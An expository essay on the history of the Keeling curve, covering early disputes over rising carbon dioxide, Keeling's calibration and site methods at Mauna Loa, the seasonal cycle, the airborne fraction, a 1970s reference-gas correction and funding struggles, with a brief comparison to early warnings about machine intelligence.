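# The Keeling curve and the credibility of distant risks: why carbon dioxide had a measured trend and machine intelligence did not

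## Carbon dioxide before 1958: a suspected rise that nobody could see

The Keeling curve is a graph of the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, since March 1958. It is named after Charles David Keeling, the American chemist who began the measurements and directed them until he died in 2005. Burning coal, oil and natural gas releases carbon dioxide, which helps to keep the Earth's surface warm. The curve climbs year after year. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (2009), by Sundquist and Ralph Keeling, Charles's son, calls it almost certainly the best-known icon of humanity's effect on the planet as a whole.

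The history of the curve bears on the more general question of how to make a danger decades away believable now, and what a measured trend contributes. A risk claim is a claim that a present process will probably cause serious harm later. The harm has not happened yet, so it cannot serve as evidence. Listeners can examine the reasoning and, if somebody has measured the process over time, the measurements. For carbon dioxide, the reasoning came some sixty years before the measurements.

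### The claim, and the ocean objection

Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which sends the energy back out as infrared radiation. Water vapour and carbon dioxide let most of the sunlight in but absorb much of the outgoing radiation, so the surface stays warmer than it would without them. Physicists call this the greenhouse effect. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius was the first to estimate carbon dioxide's share of it, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature of the Ground* (1896). Chemists then called carbon dioxide "carbonic acid", and Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages. His figure for the warming from a doubling of the gas was close to the 5.5 to 9°F (3 to 5°C) that the history-of-science magazine Distillations gives for modern models.

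Arrhenius does not explicitly suggest in that paper that burning fuel will warm the Earth, though popular accounts often say he predicted global warming there. By 1904, according to NASA Earth Observatory, he thought that industry might noticeably change the amount of carbon dioxide within a few centuries. He came to think that the result could be welcome, with milder climates, faster plant growth and more food. In his popular 1908 book, *Worlds in the Making*, he held out the hope of "more equable and better climates". Although he was the first to calculate the effect, he saw little danger in it. He also could not have looked for the rise, because, as Keeling points out in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2* (1978), the world was then burning too little fuel for anyone to expect a detectable change.

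Guy Stewart Callendar, a British engineer and amateur meteorologist, revived the idea in 1938 and went further, claiming that the rise had already begun. Scientists express the concentration in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in a million molecules of dry air. They exclude water vapour because its amount changes with the weather. Callendar compared readings from Kew, near London, which averaged 274 ppm in 1898–1901, with readings from the eastern United States, which averaged 310 ppm in 1936–1938, and attributed the difference to fuel. Twenty years later he was still arguing the point, now with values for 1955 and 1956. Bolin and Bischof recounted in the journal *Tellus* in 1970 that he found these values lay "almost on the fuel line", the concentration that the air would have reached if all the carbon dioxide from fuel had stayed in it. The values were 12%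 above a base of 290 ppm for 1900, or about 325 ppm.

Callendar had one notable ally, the physicist Gilbert Plass, who studied infrared radiation for the American military because heat-seeking missiles used it. According to Leaf's classroom case study *Enjoying the Great Outdoors*, Plass ran the greenhouse calculation on one of the new computers and concluded that human activity might warm the Earth by 1.1°C a century.

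Most scientists disagreed with both men because the oceans hold far more carbon dioxide than the air does and would presumably absorb whatever burning fuel added. According to the historian Spencer Weart in the American Institute of Physics' *Roger Revelle's Discovery*, few researchers in the mid-1950s worried that burning fuel could change the climate, an idea nearly everyone had given up decades before.

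The objection depended on how fast the sea absorbs the gas, which was poorly known. One scientist remarked in 1957 that recent estimates of how long a molecule stays in the air before entering the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years. Roger Revelle, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and Hans Suess, a chemist he had hired, addressed the question in *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean* (1957) using carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Coal and oil are so old that their carbon-14 has decayed away, so burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. In 1955 Suess had detected that dilution in recent tree rings. From carbon-14 data, they calculated that a molecule spends on the order of 10 years in the air before it dissolves, and that the oceans turn over in several hundred years. They concluded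 that the sea must have absorbed most of the carbon dioxide from fuel burned since the industrial revolution.

One paragraph of their paper, however, implies that the sea would absorb much less of the gas. Seawater is buffered, meaning that it resists changes in acidity. When carbon dioxide dissolves, a chain of reactions among the carbon compounds in the water drives part of the gas out again. Revelle calculated that the water would come into balance with the air after absorbing only about a tenth as much as a simple calculation would suggest. A 10% rise in the gas above the water therefore balances a rise of roughly 1% in the carbon dissolved near the surface. In the archives, Weart found this paragraph taped onto the original draft, where most of the surrounding text still reflected their earlier belief. Colleagues had trouble with it too. Ernest Anderson, who was doing similar calculations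 at Los Alamos, doubted Revelle's idea that 80% of the added gas would stay in the air, because nobody knew how much the forests were taking up.

Revelle and Suess expected the concentration to level off after a few centuries, at most 40% higher, if industry went on emitting at its current rate, and they did not forecast a disaster. Just before sending the paper off, Revelle added that the accumulation might become significant within decades if fuel use kept growing exponentially. In the sentence that later writers have quoted most, they wrote that human beings were carrying out a "large-scale geophysical experiment". Revelle had begun to speak in public of possible harm by the end of the century, but the American Institute of Physics essay explains that "experiment" had a benign sound in this paper and meant a fine chance to study the Earth. As late as 1966, he thought the rise called for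 more curiosity than apprehension.

Revelle and Suess judged existing data "inadequate for accurate measurement of future changes" in carbon dioxide. They pointed to the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme due to run from July 1957 to the end of 1958, as an opportunity to get better data. One historian has called their paper basically a grant proposal.

### Why nobody could check it

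The dispute had narrowed to whether the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air was rising, and by how much. Callendar's view implied a rise equal to nearly all the carbon dioxide emitted by burning fuel. If the sea was absorbing most of it, the rise would be much smaller.

Temperature measurements could not settle the question. In a climate model that Keeling cited in 1978, four times as much carbon dioxide gives 4°C of warming and eight times as much gives 6°C, so each doubling adds about 2°C. At that rate, the 12% rise that Callendar claimed would add 2 × log₂(1.12), or about a third of a degree, which is less than the ordinary difference between one year and the next in many places. Carbon dioxide was the better thing to measure. It would serve as a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters, on the assumption that the two move together.

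Tree rings offered some indirect evidence. The diluted carbon-14 that Suess found in them proved that carbon from fuel had entered the air, but not that the total had grown, since the sea might have absorbed an equal amount. Harrison Brown, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, used tree rings to estimate that carbon dioxide had risen 10% over the preceding century, but he never published the work, so it could not persuade many people.

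Answering the question required a series of repeated measurements of one quantity, made so that early and late values could be compared. Callendar instead had a collection of old readings taken by different chemists with different apparatus on two continents. Two kinds of problem can invalidate such a comparison.

The first is scatter, variation between readings that is unrelated to the long-term change. Plants draw carbon dioxide out of the air by day, and plants and soils release it at night. Chimneys add more, and in winter a layer of warmer air overhead can trap their smoke near the ground. Someone looking for a worldwide trend needs the background level, the concentration in well-mixed air away from local sources and sinks (anything that removes the gas). In the early 1950s, scientists did not yet know whether a steady background level existed.

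Calibration is the other difficulty. Calibrating an instrument means checking it against a standard of known value, so that readings taken at different times can be compared. If a chemist in 1900 read 3% too low and his successor in 1956 read correctly, their results would show a rise of about 9 ppm even if the air had not changed. Such errors are easy to make with a gas this dilute, which even at 315 ppm makes up about 0.03% of the air.

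According to Keeling, published values before 1958 ranged from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm in continental air and near the equator. The rise Callendar reported, taken at face value, was 35 ppm in some 55 years, or about 0.63 ppm a year. The spread between places was more than two hundred times that yearly change.

Assume, for illustration, that single readings scatter with a standard deviation of 20 ppm. The difference between two yearly averages, each made from N independent readings, then has a standard error of 20 × √(2/N). For one year's expected rise of 0.63 ppm to be twice that error, N has to be about 8,000. Over ten years the expected rise is ten times larger, so about 80 readings in the first year and 80 in the last are enough. Revelle expected the Geophysical Year to supply, at best, a reliable baseline for somebody to check 10 or 20 years later. But averaging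 does not reduce a calibration error, which pushes every reading the same way, so his plan would work only if the readings of 1970 were calibrated to the same scale as those of 1958.

New measurements from Scandinavia made a rise in carbon dioxide look even harder to detect. In the early 1950s Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who directed the meteorological institute at Stockholm University, was promoting a broad study of trace chemicals in the air, and Scandinavian institutions set up a network of 15 carbon dioxide stations under the general direction of Kurt Buch of Finland. An operator exposed a sample of air to a solution of barium hydroxide, which reacts with carbon dioxide, and calculated the amount of gas from the amount of hydroxide used up. The samplers took care to work in open country, away from local influences, but their readings still varied widely between stations and from day to day as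 different masses of air passed through. A map for 20 February 1955 needed contour lines to show the differences across Scandinavia. Weart's *The Discovery of Global Warming* calls the results useless for studying global warming, and quotes one expert of the time who found it "almost hopeless" to estimate long-term change reliably from such measurements.

Researchers at the stations could not tell how much of this variation was in the air and how much came from the chemistry. Sundquist and Keeling describe the wet methods as considerably less accurate than the slower physical method that Charles Keeling was using by 1955. They add that before continuous instruments it was very difficult, if not impossible, to separate real variation from contamination. The Scandinavian averages were close to Charles Keeling's daytime values, but the individual readings varied too much for anyone to see a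 small change.

At a conference in 1954, most of the planners decided instead to work towards a worldwide network, because a gas that varied so much from place to place seemed to need many stations before any overall trend would show. They also saw no need for expensive equipment. If natural differences ran to tens of parts per million, an error of a few parts per million in the chemical analysis hardly mattered, and the traditional methods would always be good enough. This reasoning was sensible given the published numbers, but it was circular, because those numbers came from the methods they seemed to justify. Keeling distrusted the numbers, though by his own account his only evidence was a few hints from his own samples.

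From about 1950 some mathematicians and engineers, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, warned that machines might come to outthink people. They too were reasoning from a process already under way, the building of better computers, to a later harm whose date nobody could predict. But Callendar and his critics agreed that they were arguing about the number of carbon dioxide molecules in a million molecules of air, which anyone with a flask and the right chemicals could try to measure. Nobody had even a crude instrument or a comparable unit for measuring the thinking of machines, or any old readings to compare with new ones.

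## How Keeling made the rise visible, 1955 to 1965

### A steady value in remote air

Keeling started measuring carbon dioxide in the air as a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology. Sundquist and Keeling recount that he was studying the carbon in river water, and the project required air measurements too. He wanted more accuracy than any instrument on the market offered. According to the American Institute of Physics, he searched the literature until he found a 1916 paper on a manometer, a device for measuring gas pressure, which he adapted with much labour.

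To analyse a sample, Keeling passed air from a glass flask through a trap cooled with liquid nitrogen, which froze the carbon dioxide and let nearly everything else through. He then warmed the frozen gas in a chamber of known volume and measured its pressure with a column of mercury. At a fixed volume and temperature, pressure is proportional to the number of molecules, so he could calculate the number of carbon dioxide molecules and compare it with the total number of molecules in the original dry air. The method required accurate measurements of volume, temperature and pressure, but no standard gas from another laboratory. A single sample took him more than an hour.

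In 1955 Keeling deliberately took his flasks into dense vegetation, where local influences should have been strongest. But around noon on sunny days, the air a few tens of metres from the plants contained about 315 ppm of carbon dioxide wherever he went. In Yosemite National Park that June, he found a lowest value of 316.2 ppm in the forest and 315.9 ppm over barren ground a few miles away. Air from ocean beaches, the Sierra Nevada and the sea near the equator had similar concentrations. He thought that midday turbulence mixed the air near the plants with the air above, and that in wild country the plants took up about as much of the gas as plants and soil released.

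The result that most impressed Keeling came in March 1956 from barren ground 3,500 metres up in California's White Mountains, where the carbon dioxide concentration hardly changed for five days. Five days on one mountain is little evidence, and he claimed a characteristic background level only for the west coast of the United States and Central America. If other remote places behaved the same way, most of the variation in the Scandinavian and older data came from local influences and poor chemistry. A few accurate stations could then be enough, instead of the large network the planners wanted.

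### The infrared analyzer and its reference gases

Early in 1956 Harry Wexler, director of research at the US Weather Bureau, invited Keeling to Washington. In a 15-minute meeting, Keeling suggested recording carbon dioxide continuously on Mauna Loa, where the Bureau was planning a building that people could live in. As far as he knew, nobody had proposed continuous measurement of the gas before. Wexler decided to support the proposal, and they discussed a second recorder for Antarctica.

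The manometer was too slow for this, so Keeling proposed a nondispersive infrared gas analyzer. The instrument sends infrared radiation through a stream of air and measures how much the carbon dioxide absorbs. Absorbing infrared radiation is also what makes carbon dioxide a greenhouse gas. "Nondispersive" means the instrument does not split the radiation into separate wavelengths. A pen records the result on a moving strip of paper.

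The manufacturer had designed the analyzer for industrial customers who did not need high accuracy. It did not claim that the analyzer was good enough for Keeling's purpose, and had none to lend him. By his own account, Keeling had not been able to test one when Wexler backed the plan, and he relied on one of the firm's engineers, who thought the device was inherently sensitive and stable. Rossby, the Stockholm meteorologist, was unimpressed by what he saw as expensive gadgetry. Keeling moved to Scripps late that summer and bought four analyzers. He sent one to the Little America station in Antarctica so hastily that it produced no useful data until 1958. He then tested the others, and by March 1957 he was continuously measuring carbon dioxide in the air at Scripps.

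The height of the pen line on an analyzer of this kind depends on the condition of the instrument as well as on the air, so Keeling had to keep comparing the air with a gas of known concentration. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide variations at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii* (Keeling, Bacastow and colleagues, 1976) describes the routine. Every 20 minutes the equipment replaced the stream of air with a reference gas for 10 minutes. The operators used the difference between the two pen lines to work out how far the air's concentration was above or below the known value.

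This only moved the problem to the reference gas. Any error in the value assigned to a cylinder would pass straight into the air measurements, and cylinders run out, so a new cylinder with a slightly wrong value could look like a change in the atmosphere. Keeling's answer was a chain of comparisons leading back to the manometer:

- Staff compared the "working" gas, the one in everyday use, 20 or 30 times with longer-lasting standards at the observatory. Scripps compared it another 30 times with its own standards, partly before and partly after its use in Hawaii, to catch any change in the cylinder.
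- Scripps compared the observatory's standards with its own at least 50 times before they went into the field and 50 times after they came back.
- Scripps compared some of its own standards at least 150 times with gases whose concentration it had measured by manometer.

Repeating the comparisons averaged out random error. A single comparison between two gases at Scripps had a standard deviation of about 0.5 ppm. The average of 30 has a random error of 0.5/√30, or about 0.09 ppm, and the average of 150 about 0.04 ppm. Keeling and colleagues estimated that the daily averages from Mauna Loa were consistent with the Scripps standards to better than 0.1 ppm, whereas the planners of 1954 had accepted errors of a few parts per million. In a 1973 letter that Sundquist and Keeling quote, Keeling wrote that technical problems like these might never all be solved "simply because they bore people".

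### Choosing the site and the hours

Mauna Loa Observatory stands on a lava flow 3,400 metres up the north slope of the volcano. The nearest extensive vegetation is about 30 km away. A layer of warm air below the observatory usually traps the moist sea-level air beneath it. In undisturbed conditions, the air at the observatory roughly represents the air above that layer across a wide band of the North Pacific.

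The site also had an obvious defect, since volcanoes emit carbon dioxide. A line of vents lies about 4 km upslope from the observatory, and until 1967 the station generated its own electricity with a diesel engine. The daily winds disturbed the measurements too. At night dry air flows down the mountain, and the measured concentration is usually steady, apart from irregular bursts when volcanic gas reaches the intake. In the morning the wind turns and brings up air from the forested lower slopes. The concentration peaks around midday, then falls by about 1 ppm on average to a low in the early evening, because plants on the lower slopes have taken up some of the gas.

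Keeling found local disturbance in about half of the Mauna Loa records. In *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (1960), he therefore reported averages only for periods when the wind blew downslope or strongly from the side and the concentration stayed nearly constant for several hours or more.

Keeling's rule for discarding readings left little room to drop the ones that spoiled the result, because it depended on the wind and the steadiness of the recorded line. It accepted steady readings whether they were high or low. The rule could still have biased the level. If the steady night air held slightly less carbon dioxide than the wider Pacific air, every year's average would be slightly low. But the bias would have had to shift upward year after year to create a false rise.

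Later events at the observatory confirmed that the disturbances were local. Workers finished a paved public road to the station in July 1969, and large midday peaks became much more common. Visitors' cars almost certainly produced the high midday readings during the station's open house at the start of January 1971. In March 1971 the staff put a locked chain across the road half a kilometre from the air intakes, and the large peaks became much rarer.

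Air samples in flasks gave a separate check. At the South Pole, the programme trained one person each year to take them. That person had to wait for a wind of at least 5 knots, breathe in, and walk ten steps into the wind without exhaling before opening the flask. By comparing flasks with the Antarctic analyzer, Keeling's group discovered that long exposure to sunlight was altering the grease on the stoppers and contaminating the samples, so it changed how it stored the flasks. At La Jolla, where Scripps is based, polluted air drifted down from Los Angeles and affected the analyzer's readings. By taking only the lowest value of each week, Keeling still got results within 2 ppm of those from the open Pacific.

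### Surveys or a continuous record

Revelle, who had hired Keeling to run the new laboratory at Scripps, accepted the infrared analyzer but wanted to use it for surveys of carbon dioxide at many places in the air and the ocean, repeated perhaps every ten years. Ships and aircraft would collect air in flasks for analysis in the laboratory. Wexler wanted continuous measurements at the new stations on Mauna Loa and in Antarctica, as Keeling had proposed.

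The case for surveys was reasonable. Nobody yet knew whether measurements from one mountain could represent the air of a hemisphere, and the main scientific dispute was about the ocean, which a recorder on a volcano could not sample. The ships and aircraft were also available only for the International Geophysical Year, whereas the observatory would still be there afterwards.

The disagreement delayed the work at Mauna Loa. When the equipment was ready, Revelle insisted that Keeling first begin the aircraft and ship sampling, and declined to sign the travel orders for Hawaii. Wexler grew anxious as the Geophysical Year ran on, and eventually sent Ben Harlin, a meteorologist who had operated the Antarctic analyzer, to install the instrument with Jack Pales, the observatory's first director. They started it in March 1958 without Keeling, who did not see the station until November.

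### The first readings

On its first day, the analyzer read within 1 ppm of the value Keeling had told Harlin to expect. Keeling later called the agreement an accident, because his estimate happened to match the typical concentration for March. The monthly average rose from 313.4 ppm in March to 314.4 ppm in April and 315.1 ppm in May, far too quickly for fuel burning to be the cause.

Power failures stopped the equipment for several weeks. When it restarted in July, the concentration was below the March value, and it fell again in August before more outages interrupted the record. Keeling began to fear that the readings would be "hopelessly erratic", which would have proved right the people who thought his precision unnecessary. By November the average had fallen to 310.6 ppm.

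The concentration then climbed month by month to 315.3 ppm in May 1959, fell to 310.5 ppm in October and started to climb again. The drift that had worried Keeling was a seasonal cycle. Plants in the northern hemisphere take carbon dioxide out of the air as they grow in summer, and plants and soils return it over the rest of the year. The May maximum at Mauna Loa came just before plants in the temperate and northern forests put out new leaves. The pattern repeated so closely in the second year that it was clear without elaborate statistics.

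Keeling had other evidence that plants caused the seasonal cycle. The cycle was larger further north, and he saw none in the southern hemisphere, which has much less vegetation on land. He also measured carbon-13, a slightly heavier form of carbon. Plants take up proportionately less of it than of ordinary carbon, so the carbon dioxide they release also contains less. In his samples from 1955 and 1956, the gas that accounted for the seasonal change had the low carbon-13 content typical of land plants. He called the conclusion tentative because he had only a few such measurements.

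The seasonal cycle was large enough to mislead occasional surveys. At Mauna Loa the concentration fell by 4.8 ppm between May and October 1959, several times the rise expected in a year. If the underlying concentration rose by 0.7 ppm a year, for example, or 7 ppm in ten years, a survey in May and another ten years later in October would find a rise of only about 2 ppm. A first survey in October and a second in May would find a rise of nearly 12 ppm. A team could avoid this error by returning in the same month, but only if it knew about the cycle, which the continuous record made plain. Looking back on the dispute, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography adds that a graph with only a few points would invite doubts about data quality and chance fluctuation that do not occur to people who see the full curve.

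### From a rise to an airborne fraction

Keeling reported the rise in 1960, after about two years of data. The evidence from Mauna Loa alone was inconsistent. The March average rose from 313.4 to 314.0 and then 314.4 ppm over three years. Between 1958 and 1959, the November average rose by 1.2 ppm and the May average by only 0.2 ppm, while the August average fell by 0.4 ppm. For the northern Pacific as a whole, he estimated an increase of between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm a year. The rise was clearer at the South Pole, where he had the longest record and there was no seasonal cycle. The concentration there was rising by about 1.3 ppm a year. According to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *The Early Keeling Curve*, the 1960 average was higher again than the 1959 average.

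Scientists could now compare the rise with the amount of fuel burned by calculating the airborne fraction, which is the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide over a period divided by the emissions over the same period. Keeling calculated that fuel burning would add 1.4 ppm a year if nothing removed the gas. The South Pole rise of 1.3 ppm a year therefore gave an airborne fraction of 93%, which would mean that the ocean was absorbing almost nothing. The northern Pacific range gave a fraction of 36% to 86%. Callendar could have taken the South Pole result as support for his view that nearly all the carbon dioxide from fuel stayed in the air.

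Keeling resisted that conclusion in the same paper. The seasonal exchange with plants was several times larger than the annual rise, so a small change in it could have offset the effect of the ocean. Four years of readings from Mauna Loa justified his caution. By early 1962, he could deduce from them that only about half of the carbon dioxide from fuel was accumulating in the air. Keeling considered the question settled in favour of Revelle and Suess. Callendar had been right that the concentration was rising, but wrong about how much of the gas stayed in the air. Pales and Keeling published the finding in detail in 1965, despite a break in the record in 1964.

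Two years of data were enough to make a rise very likely. Estimating the airborne fraction required more data because the fraction depends on the exact rate of the rise, and early estimates of that rate were poor.

Keeling and Graven (2021), in *Insights from Time Series of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Related Tracers*, set out the accounting as an equation:

M × (annual rise in ppm) = FF + LU − O − B

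FF is the carbon from fossil fuels, plus a little from making cement, and LU is the carbon from changes in land use such as clearing forest. O is the carbon that the ocean absorbs, and B is the carbon that plants and soils on land absorb. All four are in billions of tonnes of carbon a year. M converts parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to billions of tonnes of carbon, at 2.12 billion tonnes per ppm.

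From 2010 to 2019, fossil fuel and cement released 9.4 billion tonnes of carbon a year and land use another 1.6 billion, while the amount in the air grew by 5.1 billion tonnes a year. The airborne fraction, the share of emissions that stays in the air, was therefore 54% of fossil emissions (5.1/9.4) or 46% of all emissions (5.1/11.0). A quoted fraction is ambiguous unless the writer says which emissions it includes. Keeling's "half" in 1962 referred to fossil fuel alone. Keeling and Graven report that the fraction has stayed roughly constant since 1960, as the ocean and land have absorbed more carbon in step with growing emissions.

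### How scatter sets the waiting time

Keeling had a rough estimate of the rise after two years, though Revelle had expected it to take 10 or 20. A simplified calculation shows how much of the difference came from precision.

Suppose that an observer has one average for each of n consecutive years and fits a straight line through them. The averages scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the slope, which measures how far chance is likely to push the estimated yearly rise from the true one, is

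s × √(12/(n³ − n))

An observer might call a rise real only once it is at least three times its standard error. If the true rise is 0.7 ppm a year, half of the 1.4 ppm that Keeling expected from fuel, an observer with s = 0.2 ppm needs three years of data. Three standard errors come to 0.85 ppm a year after two years and 0.42 ppm a year after three. With s = 5 ppm, the observer needs 18 years, because three standard errors are still 0.74 ppm a year after 17 years and fall to 0.68 ppm a year after 18.

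| Scatter of yearly averages (illustration) | Years needed to detect a rise of 0.7 ppm a year |
|---|---|
| 0.2 ppm | 3 |
| 1 ppm | 7 |
| 2 ppm | 10 |
| 5 ppm | 18 |

By this calculation, a wait of 10 to 20 years corresponds to a scatter of roughly 2 to 6 ppm. The data published before 1958 varied enough to make Revelle's expectation reasonable.

His surveys would have done worse than the table suggests when scatter was large, because they left out the years in between. The difference between two surveys has a standard error of s√2. With 5 ppm of scatter, the surveys would have to be about 30 years apart to pass the same test. With 0.2 ppm, little more than a year would be enough. In this calculation, precision mattered more than continuity. But Keeling could hardly have made his yearly values that precise without recording continuously, because he used the continuous record to work out which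 hours to reject and what the seasonal cycle looked like.

The calculation is optimistic in some respects. It assumes that the observer knows the scatter in advance, that each year's deviation is independent of the last, and that the true rise follows a straight line. But Keeling and colleagues found that the rise slowed in the mid-1960s and then accelerated, both at Mauna Loa and at the South Pole. Three years of good measurements can show that a quantity is rising without giving a reliable rate for the next thirty. The formula also leaves out calibration error, which was later found in Keeling's record.

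### The reference-gas correction of the 1970s

In 1960 Keeling put the relative accuracy of his data, meaning how well one reading could be compared with another, at about 0.3 ppm. The absolute values were considerably less certain because he had made only a preliminary calibration of the reference gases. He expected a full calibration to reduce the absolute error to about 0.1 ppm, but the error his group eventually found was about thirty times as large.

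Scripps had prepared its reference gases by mixing carbon dioxide with pure nitrogen instead of air, because oxygen might have degraded the mixtures during storage. In the early 1970s, different kinds of infrared analyzer gave conflicting results, and the group traced the discrepancy to oxygen. Collisions with oxygen molecules affect how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation differently from collisions with nitrogen molecules. The analyzer therefore responded differently to the same concentration of carbon dioxide in air and in nitrogen, and every air measurement since the start of the programme had come out too low.

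The group ran tests in 1974 with mixtures of nitrogen, oxygen and argon. At 320 ppm the effect at sea level was 3.89 ppm, and the lower air pressure on Mauna Loa added about 0.4 ppm. Smaller adjustments partly offset these, and the whole record moved up by 2.5 to 4 ppm. The correction raised the first monthly average from 313.4 ppm to about 316 ppm.

A correction of 4 ppm equals more than five years of rise at 0.7 ppm a year, but the main conclusions still held. The rise, the seasonal cycle and the airborne fraction all depend on differences between readings, and subtracting one reading from another removes any error they share. The error was not perfectly constant, because the tests also showed that the Scripps standards had been drifting by 0.06 ppm a year, but correcting the drift made the rise slightly steeper. By Keeling and colleagues' figures, a rise from 310 to 320 ppm on the old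 scale between mid-1960 and mid-1970 becomes a rise of 10.8 ppm.

Making the same mistake consistently helped Keeling here. If Scripps had switched from nitrogen mixtures to air mixtures in 1965 without noticing the effect, the record would have jumped by several parts per million in a single year, which would have looked like a change in the atmosphere. When the group prepared new standards of carbon dioxide in air, it kept the nitrogen ones so that it could link the old scale to the new.

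Repeated comparisons inside one laboratory had not revealed the error, because all the reference gases shared it. Only a different kind of analyzer exposed it. A second measuring programme, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began at Mauna Loa in the 1970s, now provides a further safeguard. In Air & Space Magazine's *The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa*, Pieter Tans of NOAA says the two records differ by less than the thickness of the line on the graph.

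## Paying for the record, 1956 to 2026

NOAA's measurements at Mauna Loa now serve as a check on the Scripps record, but in the 1970s and 1980s officials at two federal agencies wanted them to replace it. Keeling titled his 1998 autobiography *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth*. The penalties, Sundquist and Keeling explain, were his dealings with federal programme managers who tried to cut his funding, take over his measurements, or both.

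### Spare money, 1956 to 1962

In the mid-1950s, nobody had a budget for studying carbon dioxide. The historian Spencer Weart traces the early funding in the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024). Keeling's first samples in California were funded by a foundation that car and oil companies had created to study smog, and by a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission, which was interested in isotopes in the air.

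The International Geophysical Year made money easier to find for a while. Carbon dioxide was a low priority, but Wexler found enough to buy the infrared analyzers. Keeling's proposals to the Weather Bureau allocated a large share of the budget to those instruments and to the calibration laboratory at Scripps. The Bureau split the cost of the observatory with the National Bureau of Standards, and the armed forces helped build roads in Hawaii and supported the scientists in Antarctica.

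By November 1958, eight months after the first reading at Mauna Loa, the money for the carbon dioxide measurements had nearly run out, and without more they would have had to stop. Suess asked Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 of Geophysical Year money meant for Suess's carbon-14 work, and sought funding for his laboratory from the Atomic Energy Commission instead. Weart remarks that agencies then trusted scientists to spend funds as they chose. If Suess had kept the money, Keeling would have had only eight months of interrupted data from Mauna Loa, too little to show a full seasonal cycle. The National Science Foundation (NSF), whose budget was growing partly because the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Americans, then gave Keeling a grant to continue.

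### What happened in 1963 and in 1964

Accounts disagree about the year of the first serious funding crisis. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* (2025) puts it in 1963, and UC San Diego Library's *Charles David Keeling Papers*, a guide to his archive, puts it in 1964. Money ran short in 1963, followed by a gap in the data in 1964.

In 1963 congressional budget cuts forced the Weather Bureau to stop paying for research that did not bear directly on forecasting. In August the Bureau stopped stationing its own staff at Scripps. At one point the observatory's staff heard that the station would probably close. The carbon dioxide programme needed roughly $100,000 a year. Keeling gave up the continuous analyzer in Antarctica and relied on flasks there.

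In the spring of 1964, the analyzer on Mauna Loa broke down and measurements stopped. Sundquist and Keeling attribute the interruption to budget cuts and staff reductions at Scripps and the observatory, whereas Weart emphasises the breakdown, which he learned of from a personal communication. Both explanations can be true, since a programme with fewer people takes longer to repair a delicate instrument. Charles Keeling linked the two when he cited the breakdown in a request for money to hire a full-time technician. The NSF provided the money, and the measurements resumed.

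Keeling later wrote, as quoted by Hawaiʻi Public Radio, that such programmes have "no particular priority in the funding world". He also thought that if his money had run out before he had firm results, many years might have passed before anyone produced data as good. The Scandinavian chemists eventually corrected the flaws in their methods, but winds from farmland and ocean still disturbed the air at their stations.

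### The offer to relieve Keeling of the monitoring

Late in 1965 a presidential advisory panel that included Keeling recommended that the Weather Bureau "and its collaborators" continue precise measurements of carbon dioxide for at least several decades. The collaborators were plainly Keeling's group. Within weeks L. Machta, a programme manager at the Bureau, wrote to invite the Swedish carbon dioxide expert W. Bischof to the United States for a year or more to help start a larger monitoring programme. According to Sundquist and Keeling, who found the correspondence in Keeling's files, Machta told Bischof that the panel had given the task to the Bureau's parent agency, without mentioning the collaborators. He also offered Bischof the help of a Bureau employee who had worked in Keeling's laboratory.

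Keeling went along with the plan but questioned the quality of the measurements it would produce. Machta replied on 10 March 1966 that he hoped his agency's scientists would free Keeling from having to study the long-term change. "Creative scientists such as yourself", he wrote, could then spend their time on other aspects of carbon dioxide in the air.

In April 1965, Machta had made a related proposal that the National Bureau of Standards take over the supply of reference gases. He worried that the supply might fail if Keeling lost interest or could not continue. He also thought that preparing cylinders for more and more organisations would leave Keeling less time for research.

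Sundquist and Ralph Keeling object that neither agency had yet shown it could run its own carbon dioxide programme. They also reject Machta's division between creative and operational work. Ralph Keeling is not a neutral judge of his father's dispute, and Machta's worry about continuity was reasonable. The record had broken off only a year earlier, and much of the skill needed to maintain it belonged to Charles Keeling. But giving another office responsibility for the record would not have given it that skill. The oxygen error in Charles Keeling's reference gases was still undiscovered, so a new team using different gases could have unknowingly introduced a jump into the record.

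NOAA took over supplying reference gases to other laboratories in 1995, according to *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025). By then NOAA had been measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa for two decades.

### Why a continued measurement looks routine

By 1970 severe cuts threatened the programme again. The environmental movement was pressing the government to monitor pollution, and officials put carbon dioxide into a new budget category, "Global Monitoring of Climatic Change". Funding in that category doubled twice between 1971 and 1975. In 1973 NOAA, the successor to the Weather Bureau's parent agency, saved the observatory from another round of cuts by taking over its operation. For lack of a better place, NOAA paid for the carbon dioxide work from a budget for "inadvertent climate modification". It began its own carbon dioxide record at the observatory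 in 1974.

The NSF continued to support Keeling's work at Scripps, mostly through grants lasting two or three years. But its job was to pay for new science, and its officials told him bluntly that they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. They had a fair administrative argument, since NOAA existed to observe the atmosphere and oceans and now ran the observatory, and money the NSF spent on repeating measurements was not available for new ideas. One official asked Keeling to separate the basic research in his programme from the routine monitoring, so that another agency could pay for the monitoring, but Keeling did not reply.

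The formula for the standard error of a slope, applied in the previous section to Keeling's first years, also explains why renewing the funding could look like poor value. If the scatter stays the same, extending a 20-year record to 23 years reduces the standard error of the slope by 19%. An agency that paid for those three years would get a slightly better estimate of a rise it already accepted.

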